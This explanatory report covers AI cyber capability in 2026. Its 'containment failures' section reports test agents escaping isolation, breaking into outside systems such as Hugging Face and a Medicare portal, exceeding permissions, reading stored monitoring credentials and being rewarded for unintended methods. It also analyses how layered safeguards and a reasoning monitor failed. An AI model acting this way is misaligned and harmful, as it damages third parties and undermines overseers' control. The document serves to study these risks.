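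AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a harder network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Success therefore went from no runs to all completed runs between one tested model and the next, and eleven successes in a row make a true success rate below about 70% unlikely.

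*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

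The perfect scores are weaker evidence about real companies than they appear. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic security software but nobody to respond to an attack. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

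Zero Energy also shows that partial progress has limits as a warning sign. A network without a planned route has no fixed list of steps, so it is harder to judge how close a failed attempt came. AISI could not have known from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone whether success was one model away or many.

A more realistic test would include people who detect and resist the attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, think such tests are now necessary, but warn that they cost far more to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. Even a test without defenders takes a long time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. In February, AISI had estimated that the length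 of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length doubles in about the time it takes to build a test like Zero Energy.

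## The containment failures of 2026

AISI ran its tests on simulated networks, but during 2026 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) also reached real systems from tests and training runs. Containment measures are meant to keep an agent from affecting anything outside its test. When they failed, the affected organisations usually learned of it weeks or months later, often because an AI company reviewed its own records.

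### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked it from 11 to 13 July, although Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* dates the start to 8 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

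Hugging Face noticed the attack while it was under way and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters interfered, so the team used an open-weight model instead. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible.

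OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI found that agents had broken into its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

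### What companies found in their records

The announcement led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of past evaluations. By 30 July it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. In one case the effects spread to 15 outside systems within about an hour.

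That search missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth case from January, and it disclosed the case in September. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

OpenAI's own review found an intrusion into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that took place on 18 June. The company learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports that Australia's prime minister made the case public, and that OpenAI also confirmed unauthorised access to the websites of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department. Meta confirmed a case in August, and Google confirmed one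 from May in September.

More cases have emerged since the start of October, mostly from the spring and summer. They include four OpenAI incidents, two of which the company rated as critical, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). All four date from June, and OpenAI found three of them only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one of the critical cases, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, and in the other, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed records from a government site. In a third case, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. OpenAI's public list has reached 19 incidents, the latest from 6 October.

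On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. None of those organisations had detected the intrusions themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). The foundation that runs Wikipedia found that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised test edits. The edits never appeared publicly. It also found millions of automated queries that may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

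Outside researchers found some cases before any company disclosed them. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico that the research lab Transluce uncovered. Transluce also found failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada but could not confidently link them to OpenAI. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives their dates.

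The table shows how long it took to discover the cases with known dates. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August, by Anthropic | 6 to 8 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | Late July, by Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| Google | May | Confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months to confirmation |
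| Library and Archives Canada (attempts) | 28 May and 9 June | Reported 28 September, by Transluce | 123 and 111 days to the report |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September, by OpenAI | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | During the attack, by Hugging Face; traced on 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days until OpenAI traced it |
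| OpenAI agent reaches the internet from training | September | By late September, by OpenAI | Less than 4 weeks |

The delays seem to shrink from half a year or more to less than a month, but the table cannot yet show whether detection has improved. If an incident from September takes four months to find, nobody will know of it until January 2027, so the only recent cases in the table are those found quickly.

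Detection may improve. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools, and that the company has since extended it. But many of these discoveries depended on Hugging Face catching the attack, which led OpenAI to review its records. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to do the same. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the Indian organisations, the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

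### Barriers overcome and barriers left open

Only some of these failures show capability crossing a threshold. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, and its models overcame the restrictions. Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the tests, so its models did not have to overcome any restrictions. Axios corrected its article to make this clear. Google and Meta also blamed misconfigured tests. A less capable model would have had the same access, though it might have done less with it.

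The risk of a misconfiguration depends on how often people make mistakes and how many tests they run. The consequences depend on the model, and newer models seem to do better. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is only moderately reassuring, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true.

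OpenAI's case is closer to a real threshold. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their environment, while a newer one often kept trying. A model that keeps trying can get past a barrier without being more skilled, just as repeated attempts can make an unreliable cyberattack succeed.

Some of this persistence may come from training. In a few cases, OpenAI's models received rewards after using methods that nobody intended, which makes such methods more likely in future. The company had also turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The incident shows that the test environment's isolation could no longer contain the models, but not that they could get past every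 safeguard OpenAI had.

The two kinds of failure can also overlap. In the September incident, a model gained limited internet access through a configuration mistake, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Large computer systems usually contain such mistakes, and weak models fail to exploit most of them. Better models can exploit more, so an error that was harmless last year can let a newer model escape containment.

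### Why several safeguards can fail at once

Developers usually combine safeguards, such as an isolated network, a monitor that flags suspicious behaviour and a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Suppose three such layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together 0.1% of the time. If each layer's failure rate rises to 30%, all three fail together 2.7% of the time. Tripling each layer's failure rate therefore makes a combined failure 27 times as likely.

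Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through all three layers rises from about 10% to 94%. This is slightly more than a full transition from 10% to 90%, which requires the chance of getting through in a single attempt to rise about 22-fold. The more layers there are, the less each one has to weaken to produce that rise. The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that better models double each layer's failure rate every four months:

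| Independent layers | Rise in each layer's failure rate | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22-fold | 18 months |
| 2 | 4.7-fold | 9 months |
| 3 | 2.8-fold | 6 months |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 3 months |

Adding layers therefore delays the first breach but makes the eventual transition faster. The 32-step attack behaved differently because the model's rare failures became rarer at a steady rate, whereas here its rare successes become more common.

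Near misses can give a warning if someone counts them. When each of three layers fails 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce on average one breach and nine near misses, which only the last layer stops. When each layer fails 30% of the time, they produce 27 breaches and 63 near misses. As the layers weaken, near misses become more common, but the number per breach falls from nine to about two.

This arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently. If a shared weakness defeats all of them 1% of the time, three layers that each fail 10% of the time will fail together about 1.1% of the time, 11 times as often as independent layers would. A fourth layer would only lower this to about 1.01%.

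The incidents exposed several shared weaknesses. Agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, so a breach of one layer exposed part of another. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning on its first three incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that its environment wasn't real. Irregular was the testing partner for both Anthropic and Meta, so a weakness in its methods could affect both developers.

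Better models can also weaken every layer at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced the connections that models in training might use to reach the internet, but kept some for tasks such as logging. It then used AI agents to look for weaknesses, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched the vulnerabilities. Counting each service as a separate safeguard would have overstated the protection, because one improvement in the agents' skill affected nearly all of them.

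### Pauses, new requirements and a shelved model

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

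In September, OpenAI adopted a policy for disclosing incidents and published its first six reports under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month it paused training again after discovering that an agent in training had reached the internet. It resumed on 1 October and now trains its most advanced models without internet access. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was analysing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

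OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model completed more tasks than its predecessors but did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI continued work on later models, and GPT-6.2 Astra was ready for AISI's tests by December.

Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations that could reach the internet and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. It also gave METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

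### Did the warnings arrive in time?

Warning signs preceded the Hugging Face attack. By June, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 24 milder incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's own safety documents. In May and June, agents in OpenAI's training runs communicated with each other and reached the internet, though the company had enabled neither. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

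Two weeks remained after that alert, far longer than OpenAI needed to stop the test. The agency in the invented timetable ran out of time because its countermeasure took 28 days to work. OpenAI had a fast countermeasure, like Fermi's cadmium strips, but did not use it. Stopping the test was a harder decision in June than it seems now, especially if most such alerts prove harmless. But OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

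In Anthropic's cases, the evidence existed but nobody had looked for it. The record of the January intrusion was more than five months old when the attack on Hugging Face took place. Anthropic's July search took at most nine days, so a similar search in the spring might have uncovered the problem before the later incidents. However, even the July search missed the January case.

The attack on Hugging Face may still have been a useful warning of something worse. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, which notes that the weaknesses were found in tests and not in a criminal campaign. The September incident partly shows whether OpenAI used that warning well. The company had spent weeks strengthening its defences, but an agent still reached the internet. This time, OpenAI paused training and disclosed the incident within the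 same month. Its response to the warning limited this failure but did not prevent it. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks, have since found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

Most of these cases were found only because a developer had records to search. CERT-In's investigations also uncovered attackers who deliberately used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. These attackers got from first entry to final damage in a few hours, a process that used to take days. If such tools run on the attackers' own computers, no AI company has a transcript to review.

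## Automated fraud and theft when an attack starts to pay

The attackers that CERT-In uncovered in India wanted money, so they had a reason to hold back that an agent in a test does not have. For anyone who attacks for profit, an attempt is worth making, on average, if

p × R > C

An attack pays on average when pR > C, where p is the chance of success, R is the return from a success, and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a fraudster can reach 10,000 identical targets, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success brings in $100. An attempt then returns $1 on average. If each attempt costs $1.05, trying every target costs $10,500 and brings in about $10,000, so a fraudster who knows the odds won't do it. At 95 cents, the same campaign costs $9,500 and makes a profit of about $500. The number of victims goes from none to about 100 because the targets are identical, so attacking only some of them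 is never more profitable than attacking all or none.

Luck makes the threshold slightly less sharp. The number of successes in 10,000 attempts typically varies by about ten either way, so a fraudster who pays 95 cents per attempt still loses money about 29% of the time. Someone who repeats the campaign often enough can ignore this variation. Real targets also differ in value, which makes the jump less abrupt.

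### Stealing from copies of smart contracts

Outsiders can rarely measure p, R and C for a real crime, but they can for thefts from smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency on a blockchain without a person approving each payment, and a flaw in it can let an attacker take the money. Because a blockchain is a shared public ledger, researchers can copy it onto their computers, let an AI agent attack the copy, and count how much the agent would have stolen.

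Xiao, Killian and colleagues published such a study with Anthropic in December 2025. They collected 405 contracts that real thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and gave ten models up to eight tries at robbing a copy of each. Together, the models robbed 207 of the copies, for a simulated $550.1 million. Models may have read about the older thefts during training, so the researchers also looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together robbed 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents had robbed 2% of the same contracts, for about $5,000.

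Xiao and colleagues calculated that the simulated revenue had doubled every 1.3 months. That rate is a poor guide to how fast real theft would grow, because two contracts made up 92% of the total and the other 17 were worth only about $370,000 together. The growth therefore mostly reflects when models became able to exploit those two contracts.

The study also found that better models can raise R as well as p. In one case, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for more places where the flaw applied. How much thieves took from a contract depended on how much money it held and had almost no relation to the complexity of its code.

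Attacks also became cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful theft fell by 70.2%, though a chart in the same study shows 65.8%. An attacker could get roughly three times as many successes from the same computing budget as six months before. Xiao and colleagues also give a slower rate, with token costs falling roughly 22% every two months. Even at that rate, the cost in the example above would fall from $1.05 to 95 cents in about 25 days, less time than the agency in the invented timetable took to spot a rise in its monthly figures.

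### A profit of $218

Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that someone had already exploited, so the benchmark could not show whether looking for new flaws is profitable. To find out, on 3 October 2025 the researchers tested agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The contracts all came from a single blockchain and had public code and at least $1,000 that a thief could in principle reach by trading. GPT-5 made one attempt on each, at a total cost of $3,476, or $1.22 per attempt, and found two new flaws together worth $3,694.

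The success rate was therefore 0.07%, the return was $1,847 per success, and p × R was $1.30. The attack was 8 cents per attempt above break-even. If the agent had found the same two flaws at other prices, the result would have been:

| Cost per attempt | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1.56 (22% cheaper gives $1.22) | $4,456 | −$762 |
| $1.22 (measured) | $3,476 | $218 |
| $0.95 (22% cheaper) | $2,711 | $983 |
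| $0.74 (22% cheaper again) | $2,115 | $1,579 |

Near the threshold, a 22% fall in cost makes the profit four and a half times as large.

But two successes are too few to show whether the attack was above or below the threshold. They are consistent with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 flaws found per test, which would put the return per attempt between 16 cents and $4.70. The first flaw was worth about $2,500, so the search would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed the second.

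The $3,476 includes the 2,847 attempts that found nothing, but not the cost of building the tool or laundering the money, or the risk of being caught. In the simulation, the agents started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, far more working capital than most thieves have.

Competition also lowers what a thief can expect to earn, and other people found both flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the first flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. A real attacker found the second flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000. If two equally good automated thieves searched the same contracts, each could expect about 65 cents per attempt, well below the $1.22 an attempt costs. Competition therefore limits how many thieves can profit, but victims lose their money whichever thief arrives first.

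The attack could be more profitable than this result suggests. The first flaw was worth nearly $19,000 in June, so a thief who searched continuously, rather than on one day in October, might have found it when it was worth the most and earned several times the cost of the search.

### Emails written for one person

Targeted phishing, in which a fraudster writes an email to get a particular person to click a harmful link, used to take a lot of human work. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) assumed that emails written entirely by a language model would succeed 30% of the time, compared with 66% for traditional targeted emails. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and sent them emails whose links harmlessly recorded a click. An ordinary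 phishing email got 12% of recipients to click, while emails from human experts and from a fully automated AI system each got 54%.

Heiding and colleagues then estimated whether each method would pay. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, a rate they took from legitimate online marketing, and that each success brings in $136. With the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour as the cost of a fraudster's time, their figures give:

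| Per email | Ordinary | Human expert | Automated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person spends | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Average return | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost | $1.38 | $2.75 | $0.14 |

The AI was no more persuasive than the experts, but it cut the cost about twentyfold, from well above the return to well below it. Building the system would take an estimated $16,120 of an engineer's time, so a fraudster would need about 10,200 targets to recover that cost. If only 0.6% of clicks led to money, the fraudster would need about 54,000.

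However, the model exaggerates the change. It counts 15 minutes of work for every ordinary email, though fraudsters send the same text to thousands of people. The expert email in this experiment also went to a group of 25. If the half hour spent writing it is divided among those 25 people, the cost falls to about 12 cents each, and the campaign would already have been profitable without AI. AI has the clearest advantage when every recipient needs a different email, which Heiding and colleagues expect for large and varied groups.

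The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. By its own numbers, automated phishing would lose money even at Russian wages if a person had to spend more than about 32 minutes following up each click. Once the emails are almost free, whether the fraud is profitable depends on this remaining human work.

Better filters could have the same effect. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, it recognised 97.25% of them. If a filter stopped that share of automated emails, the return per email would fall from $1.72 to under 5 cents, which would not cover the computing and the web addresses. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Claude judged all of them correctly, yet with so few, the share of legitimate emails it would wrongly block could be as high as 15%, and no company could use a filter with that error rate.

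### Crime in 2026

The FBI received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023, before Heiding and colleagues published their experiment. These two totals cannot show whether AI contributed to the rise, and many victims never file a report.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), AI lowers the skill and labour that each criminal campaign needs but leaves the possible payoff much the same, so targets that were barely worth attacking become profitable. This is the change that the break-even condition would suggest. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

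The clearest example of cheap labour is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep talking. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages. At 30 seconds per message, about 250 people would have to work full-time for two weeks to send that many. The studio still paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users the apps were genuine.

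Some criminals paid nothing for their AI. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, and affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters moved their attacks onto the accounts of companies they had already broken into. Their C excludes the price of computing, so a calculation based on list prices can predict that attacks will become profitable later than they actually do.

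Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they aren't typical. The cases show that some attacks are now profitable, but not how much fraud there is in total. Anthropic also sees only the misuse of its own models.

Cryptocurrency thefts offer a rough count of attacks. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reported in May that a record number of thefts hit decentralised finance (lending and trading services built on smart contracts) in April, almost double March's total. Most were small, as the break-even condition predicts when cheaper searches make poorer targets worth attacking.

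It isn't clear that AI caused the rise. The security researchers Bloomberg interviewed inferred that attackers were using AI mostly from how sophisticated the attacks were, and partly from the sudden rise itself. The second inference is circular if the rise is then used as evidence of AI's effects.

Two large thefts took most of the money, almost $600 million together. In one of them, the thieves spent months posing as a trading firm to win the trust of people who worked on Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, and took more than $280 million. A return that large already justified months of human work, so making each attempt cheaper would have changed little. Total losses can therefore rise much more slowly than the number of attacks, because AI mostly adds cheap attacks on small targets, while a few rich targets account for most of the losses. A single theft can still affect other services.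 After the second large theft, depositors withdrew about $9 billion in two days from a lending service that the thieves had used to launder the proceeds.

### Cost per success as a warning sign

Counting attacks gives a late warning, because in the example with identical targets the count stays at zero until the attack becomes profitable. The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding, so researchers can measure it while the attack still loses money. An attack is profitable when the ratio of this cost to the return is below 1. In the test on new contracts, the cost per success was $1,738 and the return was $1,847, a ratio of 0.94.

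If the ratio is now 2 and falls by 22% every two months, it will reach 1 in about five and a half months. That is about twice as long as the agency in the invented timetable needed to respond. Fermi's ratio of pile size to neutron count gave the same kind of warning.

The thefts of 2026 fit this order of events. The test that put the ratio just below 1 took place about six months before the record number of thefts in April, and its result had been public for about four of those months. If AI did cause much of the rise in thefts, the cost measured in that test was an early sign of it.

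The signal can change abruptly, because the success rate can jump when a developer releases a new model. A fivefold rise, like the one in Palisade's copying tests, would cut the ratio from 2 to 0.4. The signal is also hard to measure precisely when successes are rare. To know the cost per success to within about 30%, the researchers would have needed about 43 finds, not two. That would cost about $75,000, which is cheap compared with the losses, but it would also take more than 60,000 contracts, over 20 times as many as passed the researchers' filters.

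Benchmarks avoid this problem by using contracts with known flaws, but they leave out the search for flaws, which was most of the cost. *CyberChainBench* (2026) gives agents a hint about which part of the program to examine and does not penalise failed attempts, so an agent could score well with an attack that loses money in practice. A model's general ability is not a reliable guide either. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.1% at exploiting flaws, slightly ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.3%, although Opus was much better at finding them.

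Researchers also disagree about which stage is hardest. The original EVMBench study concluded that finding the flaw was the main obstacle. But two engineers at the investment firm a16z, whom Bloomberg cites, found that their AI always identified the flaw but could not fully work out how to profit from it. Measuring how close an attack is to being profitable therefore requires testing all of it, from finding the flaw to taking the money.

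Defenders can use the same agents at the same price. For $1.22, a developer can check a contract for flaws before putting it into use, when no one can steal from it yet. A warning about a flaw helps only if someone acts on it. Xiao and colleagues tried to alert the developers of both flawed contracts, but one never replied, and the researchers found no way to contact the other.

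## Vulnerability reports that outrun the people who fix software

Even when a developer replies to a warning, it still has to wait in a queue. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check most reports, approve a fix and release it. If reports keep arriving faster than people can handle them, the queue grows without limit, but delays become long even before that point.

### How a queue behaves near capacity

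Suppose a team can handle 100 reports a week, one after another and around the clock. If reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of work, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion is

average time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Reports arriving per week | Average time per report | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 hours | 1 |
| 90 | 17 hours | 9 |
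| 95 | 34 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | keeps growing | grows by 10 a week |

Reports have to wait even when the team has time to spare, because they arrive in bunches and the team can't use quiet days to work on reports that haven't arrived yet. At 90 reports a week the team soon clears a bunch, but at 99 it has time for only one extra report a week, so the next bunch usually arrives before the team has cleared the last one.

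If a team can handle 100 vulnerability reports a week but receives 110, its backlog reaches 520 after a year, and a new report waits more than five weeks. If the team then raises its capacity to 120, the backlog shrinks by only 10 reports a week and takes another year to clear.

The ratio of arriving reports to capacity works like k in Fermi's pile. As the ratio nears 1, the number of open reports rises as steeply as the number of neutrons does in the pile. Real teams can skip reports or work late, so the formula predicts the shape of an overload better than it predicts exact delays.

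### Clarkesworld and curl

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received more machine-written stories than its staff could handle. Its editor, Neil Clarke, normally banned about ten people a month from submitting stories, mostly for plagiarism. He banned about 100 in January and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February for submitting machine-written stories. The stories were poor, but the staff had to open them to find that out. Clarke closed submissions on 20 February and reopened them the next month.

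The curl project makes free software that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. It began paying rewards for security reports in April 2019. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, on the "never-ending slop submissions" that later took up his team's time. According to LWN, he first asked people submitting reports to say whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed some in public. The project ended the rewards in January 2026.

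As with automated fraud, AI had made each attempt take so little effort that even a tiny chance of a reward was enough. The curl team could not make attempts harder, but it could remove the reward. Both Clarke and Stenberg protected their staff by reducing submissions, which is much faster than adding capacity but can turn away good work. Larger projects are better able to cope. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that the flood was hitting the most popular projects, and that smaller teams with fewer resources feared they would be next.

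The reports to curl have since become much better, but they still take a lot of time. The team has confirmed 81 vulnerabilities this year. In October it brought a release forward to fix one significant flaw and fixed 21 others at the same time (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). On 5 November, curl received 45 reports in a single email from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service the project had asked to join.

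According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged five of the 45 findings to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Maintainers have to read every report, and correct ones also need a repair. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg wrote, and he was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed so minor.

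### Project Glasswing's patching record

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The model was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and Anthropic said at the launch that it had already found thousands of serious flaws. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

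Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for all severities on the same date. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

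| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported and patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those 23 weeks Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week, and maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that pace they would need nearly four years to deal with the reports they already have. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers will decide that some reports need no fix, as curl's did, and may have patched others without Anthropic noticing.

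Another queue builds up before the reports reach maintainers. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 more directly to maintainers without that check. Nobody outside Anthropic had yet examined the remaining 28,000 or so candidates. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. The delay also protects maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic in May to report more slowly, but it leaves the flaws in the software, where someone else can find them.

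Critics consider the programme's results much worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 fixes. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, took this number from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which has long differed from the totals on Anthropic's dashboard. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The ledger probably undercounts, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

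VulnCheck also interprets a jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 in two months as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity's better evidence that delay matters is that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. His criticism of the severity ratings is also well supported. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

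Outsiders can check only part of Project Glasswing. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without giving details. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without those fixes appearing in the public count.

### The national database and the race to install patches

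A published software flaw usually gets an identifier called a CVE. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then add a severity score and a list of affected products, which companies use to decide what to patch first. NIST, the government agency that runs the database, has struggled to keep up for more than two years.

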